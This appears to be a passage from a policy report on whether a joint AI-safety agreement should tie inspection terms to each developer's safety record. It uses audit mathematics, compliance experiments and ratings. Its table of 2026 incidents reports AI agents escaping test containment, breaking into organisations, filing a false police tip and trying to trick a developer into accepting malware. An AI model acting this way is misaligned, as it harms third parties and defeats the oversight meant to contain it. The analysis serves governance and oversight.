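A joint agreement can give all its members the same inspection terms. It can also vary them by the capability of each member's models, or by each member's *safety record*, meaning its known incidents, the promises it has kept and broken, and how it has handled problems. *Record-based terms* tighten or loosen as that record changes.

Identical terms are the easiest to negotiate, because members don't have to judge each other and none can complain of discrimination. But checks strict enough for the least trustworthy member intrude on the others more than their conduct warrants. Terms based on capability follow the damage a model could do, which evaluators can at least partly test. But Anthropic, Google and OpenAI would probably all land in the top group, so the rule would not separate careful developers from careless ones. Governments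 sometimes use cruder criteria, such as how a developer releases a model rather than what the model can do. The Trump administration told developers that its planned voluntary tests would not cover open-weight models (Pardesi and Dey, 2026, *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing*).

Nuclear inspectors and insurers already take past records into account. The IAEA inspects a country less after a clean finding, and American nuclear plants with top grades pay lower insurance premiums.

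### What a clean audit leaves in doubt

The same audit proves less about a developer that was more likely to be hiding something in the first place. Suppose that, judging by their records, there is a 5% chance that developer A is hiding a breach and a 20% chance that developer B is. An auditor catches half of all hidden breaches and never raises a false alarm. (These numbers are invented.)

Imagine 1,000 developers like A. Fifty hide a breach and the auditor catches 25 of them, so 975 pass, including the 25 that got away with it. A clean audit therefore leaves a 2.6% chance that A is hiding a breach. Of 1,000 developers like B, 200 hide a breach, 100 of these escape the auditor, and 900 pass. A clean audit of B leaves 11% doubt. In general, if p is the chance of a hidden breach before the audit and d is the share of breaches the auditor catches, the remaining doubt is

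p(1 − d) / (1 − pd)

The auditor would have to catch about 89% of breaches to reduce the doubt about B to 2.6%. Identical audits would treat the two developers equally but leave the other members with four times as much doubt about B.

Repeated audits by the same method tend to miss the same breaches, so auditors probably need deeper access to B, not just more visits. Three audits that each catch half of all breaches would together catch 87.5%, which is nearly enough, but only if they were independent. B may refuse deep access, which in the earlier example cost a developer 40 when the agreement was worth only 25 to it. B might accept it temporarily. If those are yearly figures, one year of deep access and three years of light access at 5 each would cost B 55 over four years, for a benefit of 100.

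Capability still matters. If B's models are weaker and a hidden breach at B would do only a quarter as much harm as one at A, 11% doubt about B is about as worrying as 2.6% doubt about A. It therefore makes sense to set terms by capability first and then adjust them for safety record.

### Harrington's two groups

Another argument, from the economist Winston Harrington, doesn't require anyone to predict who will cheat. In *Enforcement leverage when penalties are restricted* (1988), he tried to explain why many firms obey regulations even when the expected fines are low. *An Experimental Study of Compliance and Leverage in Auditing and Regulatory Enforcement* (Cason and Gangadharan, 2006) describes his model and reports a laboratory test of it.

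In the model, an agency divides firms into two groups. Firms in the lenient group face few inspections and a small fine, while firms in the strict group face more inspections and a larger fine. A firm in the lenient group moves to the strict group if an inspector catches it violating the rules. If an inspector finds a firm in the strict group complying, the firm has a fixed chance of moving back.

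In the experiment, inspectors visited the lenient group 20% of the time and fined violators 50. They visited the strict group 50% of the time and fined violators 300, so the expected fine there was 150 a round. Suppose that complying costs 200 a round. If only the fine mattered, a firm in the strict group would do better to violate. But a firm that keeps violating never leaves that group, and because the game lasted ten rounds on average, it could expect to pay about 1,500. If a complying firm has a 90% chance of release after each inspection, a firm that complies until its release and then goes back to violating can expect to pay about 880. The prospect of release therefore makes firms comply when the fine alone wouldn't, an effect economists call *leverage*.

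The drawback is that such a firm breaks the rules whenever it is in the lenient group. An environmental agency with a small budget may accept this, but in an agreement on dangerous AI, even the lightest checks have to deter cheating on their own.

The threat of stricter inspection may work better on AI developers than the model predicts, because the model includes no cost of inspection for an honest firm. With the experiment's numbers, firms in the lenient group comply only if compliance costs less than the expected fine of 10 a round. That threshold would rise to about 46 if each round in the strict group also cost a firm 100 in disruption. A deep audit takes staff time and exposes a developer's secrets, so even a developer that planned to comply under strict terms would want to avoid those terms.

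Cason and Gangadharan had 114 students at Purdue University play the part of firms. The table shows how often students in the strict group violated the rules.

| Cost of complying | 10% chance of release: predicted | 10% chance of release: observed | 90% chance of release: predicted | 90% chance of release: observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0% | 22% | 0% | 18% |
| 200 | 100% | 49% | 0% | 37% |
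| 375 | 100% | 81% | 100% | 64% |

The students responded to the incentives, but less sharply than the theory predicts. A better chance of release made them comply more at every cost, although the difference was small at a cost of 100. Cason and Gangadharan think the students made mistakes, and made fewer when mistakes were expensive. In the lenient group, students violated 73% to 93% of the time at these three costs, much as the theory predicts.

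Easy release also led to more violations overall when complying cost 200. Students with a 90% chance of release violated in about 70% of all rounds, compared with 58% for those with a 10% chance. The students with the higher chance spent more time in the lenient group, where nearly everyone violated.

Baris, Gupta and Araral, in *Discretionary Enforcement and Strategic Compliance*, ran a related experiment with 164 people in India, Singapore and Kazakhstan. People playing firms again complied more than a simple theory predicts. But those playing the inspecting board chose a cheap audit with a low detection rate in over 60% of rounds. An agreement should therefore specify how thorough the strict audits must be rather than let the evaluator decide.

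Evidence from real firms is thinner. Cason and Gangadharan cite a study of American paper mills, in which inspectors came more often for one or two quarters after finding a violation. Another study found that inspections of Canadian petroleum storage sites deterred later violations, but only slightly.

Economists have also questioned the theory. Raymond (1999), in *Enforcement leverage when penalties are restricted*, points out that Harrington's results depend heavily on assuming that all firms are identical and that the agency knows their compliance costs. Neither assumption holds for AI developers. *Regulatory dealing* proposes that compliance is high for a different reason, because an agency tolerates some violations in exchange for better behaviour elsewhere. An evaluator who made such deals would have to tell the other members about them, or the leniency would look like favouritism.

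The experiments suggest that people behave better when doing so gets them out of strict inspection. The students in Cason and Gangadharan's study earned about $13 each, so their choices are weak evidence of what a company would do with billions of dollars at stake.

### What a record measures

The number of incidents a developer knows about depends on how hard it looks for them as well as on how safe it is. Suppose one developer has 10 incidents and finds 9, while another has 20 and finds 4. The first has half as many incidents but appears more than twice as dangerous.

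A developer that searches its test runs for incidents can end up with a worse safety record than one that never looks. In 2026, after OpenAI acknowledged its part in the attack on Hugging Face, Anthropic went through 141,006 of its own test runs and found three incidents, according to Sharma (2026), in *From chatbots to hackers*. Reuters' *How Claude and Open AI models hacked companies* (2026) reports that two of the three affected organisations hadn't noticed anything until Anthropic told them. Without the search, the public might never have known. Anthropic had relied on an AI agent to do the search, and it missed a fourth incident, which Anthropic found in August while collecting transcripts for METR, according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic admit rogue AI agents did more than first thought*.

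An evaluator can estimate how many incidents a developer misses by doing a separate search. Say the second developer has recorded four incidents, and the evaluator finds five, only one of which is in the developer's records. The developer seems to find about a fifth of its incidents, so its four recorded incidents suggest a total of about 20. Biologists estimate fish populations in much the same way. The estimate will be too low if both searches find the same obvious incidents, but still much better than a count of what the developer has reported.

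Developers also need a common definition of an incident. OpenAI told ITPro that the AI community has no clear standard for reporting misaligned behaviour. Without a standard, a developer that reports every case of an agent posting spam on a wiki will have a longer record than a developer that reports only break-ins.

### The incidents of 2026

The table covers the main publicly known incidents at four developers as of 24 October 2026. It draws on the Associated Press's *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (2026) and an earlier edition, with details from Reuters, Sharma, ITPro and Tom's Guide's *AI agents are going rogue*.

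| Developer | Incident | When it happened | When it became public | How it became public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Attack on Hugging Face | 11–13 July | July; OpenAI acknowledged its role on the 21st | OpenAI's statement. It had not detected the attack until others had contained it and the FBI knew |
| OpenAI | Agents leaving messages on ten other websites | Not reported | September | Six independent investigators, through Reuters |
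| OpenAI | Entry into an Australian Medicare statistics portal | 18 June | 24 September | Australia's prime minister |
| OpenAI | Unexpected use of US government websites | Not reported | 25 September | OpenAI's own review |
| Anthropic | Breaches of three organisations | From April | 30 July | Anthropic's own review |
| Anthropic | A fourth incident during a test | January | September | Anthropic, after collecting records for METR |
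| Anthropic | False tip to Philadelphia police | 18 July | 9 October | Anthropic's report |
| Anthropic | Attempt to trick a software developer into accepting malware | Summer | 23 October | Anthropic's report on an internal review |
| Meta | Breach of one company | Not disclosed | 5 August | Meta, confirming a press report |
| Google | Breaches of three companies | May | 18 September | Google, after an inquiry by The Wall Street Journal |

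Incident counts are an unreliable way to rank developers by safety. OpenAI would rank last by a wide margin, since Tom's Guide reports that the company has notified more than 100 organisations that its agents may have affected. Anthropic has disclosed six incidents, Google three and Meta one, so Meta would rank as the safest. But Meta hasn't said when its incident happened, and it may have disclosed only one because it has searched less or published less. Calculating each company's incident rate would also require knowing how many tests it ran.

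The causes are more informative. OpenAI's agents got around the restrictions meant to contain them, while the other three companies blamed misconfigured test environments that were left connected to the internet. Irregular, an outside firm that ran the tests in the Meta and Google cases, told Reuters that Meta's incident was the "exact same evaluation-environment issue" that Anthropic had disclosed a week earlier. The companies are responsible for supervising their contractors, but a mistake they share doesn't help distinguish them.

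Anthropic's later disclosures complicate the contrast with OpenAI. In the malware case, the UK's AI Security Institute was testing the model Mythos 5. Anthropic said it was "very difficult" to dissuade the model from its attack, even by telling it that it was dealing with real people.

The way each incident became public is some evidence of a company's candour. Anthropic disclosed all of its own incidents, although the UK institute presumably knew about the one in the institute's test. Google and Meta spoke after journalists had begun asking questions or had already published. OpenAI disclosed some incidents, and outsiders revealed others. Australia's prime minister complained that OpenAI had taken too long over the Medicare portal incident, which became public 14 weeks after it happened. But Anthropic took 12 weeks to disclose the false police tip, and about eight months to disclose the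 January incident because it hadn't known about it. To judge a company's honesty, an evaluator needs to know when the company discovered an incident, which usually only its internal records can show.

These incidents justify closer checks on how OpenAI contains its agents, because the agents got out, OpenAI didn't notice in time, and it has conceded that early warning signs could have triggered a faster response. The incidents don't justify ranking the other three developers. Even OpenAI's position in a ranking may partly reflect how closely it has been examined, since METR and Redwood investigated it on site and several other groups have searched the internet for traces of its agents.

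### Grades and kept promises

Published ratings could replace a count of incidents. For the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, from tests for dangerous abilities to whistleblowing policies. Anthropic got a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C, and Meta a D+. Three companies, including xAI, failed.

The panel considered evidence only up to 3 June 2026, before most of that summer's incidents came to light. It ranked OpenAI first for risk assessment, partly because of its work with external testers. A few weeks later, OpenAI's agents broke out during a test. The grade wasn't necessarily wrong, because the panel was judging how broadly OpenAI tested its models, not whether its test environments would contain them. But a member that used the grade to decide how closely to inspect OpenAI would have been relying on a measure that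 didn't cover containment.

The Future of Life Institute admits that it relies mainly on public information, can't verify what companies claim, and struggles to tell a secretive company from a careless one. It doesn't assess how well companies protect their model weights, because they rarely disclose this. Mistral, a French developer that lets users download its models, received the lowest grade. It didn't answer the institute's survey, and it said the framework didn't suit its approach, according to AFP's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*. Mistral's complaint may be an excuse, but a joint agreement that used these grades would have to address it.

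The overall grade also combines very different matters, including military contracts, watermarks and whether a company had endorsed a call to prohibit superintelligence for now. These are poor evidence of whether a company would hide a training run, though they may be good reasons to admire or distrust it. Evaluators could make better use of the index as a list of weaknesses to examine at each company.

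Studies of whether companies keep their promises seem closer to what an agreement needs. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored 16 companies on eight promises they had made to the Biden administration, using 30 yes-or-no questions and the evidence each company had published by the end of 2024. OpenAI scored 83%, Anthropic 80%, Google 77% and Meta 67%. The average for all 16 was 53%.

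The top three companies are only two questions apart, which is too small a gap to justify different inspections. The two researchers who did the scoring initially disagreed on about a quarter of their decisions, often because the promises were vague, and they settled these cases by discussion with their co-authors. Wang and colleagues also counted only what companies disclosed about themselves, so a company could keep a promise without disclosing it and score zero on it. Conversely, some companies got credit for the promise to watermark audio and video simply because they don't produce any.

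Judging developers by whether they kept their promises can also reward those that promised little. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) rated the safety policies of twelve companies and found the commitments too vague to tell whether a company had kept them. Promises to publish something are easier to check. At a 2024 summit in Seoul, twenty companies agreed to publish a safety policy, and *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) reports that eight had not done so. But Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta all have, so this test doesn't distinguish between them either.

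Companies can also revise a promise before it comes due. The Future of Life Institute says all four companies have weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally. It is debatable whether a company that openly changes its policy has broken its word. An agreement can avoid this debate by counting only promises that members make in the agreement itself, in terms that an evaluator can test and no member can change alone.

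### Rules for using a record fairly

If every reported incident brings stricter inspection, developers have a reason to search less and to define incidents narrowly. Everyone would lose by this, since it was OpenAI's admission that prompted Anthropic to search its own records. An agreement could give credit for prompt reporting:

> "A member that knew about an incident and did not report it will face stricter terms, but an incident that a member reports within three days of discovering it will not by itself lead to stricter terms."

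Inspectors would still investigate a serious incident that the developer had reported on time. The developer would also face stricter terms if it failed to fix the cause.

Murphy and Stranlund tested rewards for self-reporting in laboratory experiments and found that policies could encourage many firms to disclose violations without harming the environment, but only when firms knew at no cost whether they had complied. When firms had to spend money to find out, getting many of them to disclose made environmental quality worse. AI developers also have to spend money to find violations, because somebody has to search a vast number of transcripts. An agreement that gives developers credit for reporting should therefore also require them to search, and the evaluator should check how thorough the search was.

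Serious incidents are also too rare to compare reliably. Suppose one developer averages one serious incident a year and another averages two, and the incidents happen independently and at random. In a given year, the safer developer has a 39% chance of having at least as many incidents as the other. Members would learn more from common events, such as near misses, late reports and faults that return after a developer said it had fixed them. These also show how a developer handles problems, which it can control more than whether an agent escapes in a particular month.

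Rivals could abuse the power to judge a developer's safety record. If members voted on who faces stricter terms, they could slow down a competitor just before it released a new model, and that competitor might sue them under antitrust law. People with no stake in any developer should therefore make the decision, give their reasons to all the members, and apply criteria that the members agreed on beforehand. Anthropic's treatment of evaluators is an example of what to avoid, since Anthropic alone decides when a new evaluator has earned the right to publish without its approval.

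Stricter terms also need an end date. Cason and Gangadharan describe a version of Harrington's model that adds a third group for habitual offenders, which no firm can leave. Adding this group greatly reduces violations as long as inspectors make no mistakes. If inspectors sometimes condemn an honest firm, every firm eventually ends up in the third group. At the 2% false alarm rate in the earlier example, with four inspections a year, an honest developer has a 33% chance of at least one false finding within five years. Such a developer needs a right to appeal, and a way back to normal terms if the appeal fails.

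A developer's return to lighter terms should depend on evidence as well as time, because it could behave well for the required period and then start cheating again. Cason and Gangadharan cite a tax experiment in which people did this when a failed audit led only to audits of future years, but complied more when it led to audits of past years. AI developers keep extensive logs, so an agreement could let the evaluator search a member's earlier records after finding a breach. This would reduce what members could gain by cheating before they were caught.

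### Positions on record-based terms

Proposals for AI developers mostly vary the terms on grounds other than a developer's safety record. Brundage and colleagues and the Frontier Model Forum would let access depend on factors such as risk. Wang and colleagues would tailor promises to particular companies or to their role in the supply chain, because it makes little sense to ask a company that hardly develops models to guard model weights. These arguments show that identical terms can be unsuitable, but they don't establish that a bad record should lead to stricter ones.

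Governments objected to unequal treatment when the IAEA began writing a separate inspection plan for each country, and AI developers could likewise object to an evaluator who trusted one of them more than another. It is unclear which developers would object, since that may depend on how safety records are measured. Anthropic would benefit if the terms were based on the Safety Index, and Meta would benefit if they were based on the number of known incidents.

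Public officials already respond to a company's record. Pardesi and Dey report that a group of Republican state attorneys general asked OpenAI to preserve its documents on the Hugging Face breach. Such scrutiny has no agreed threshold or end date, so a developer with a poor record might prefer written terms that set out what it had to do for the scrutiny to end.
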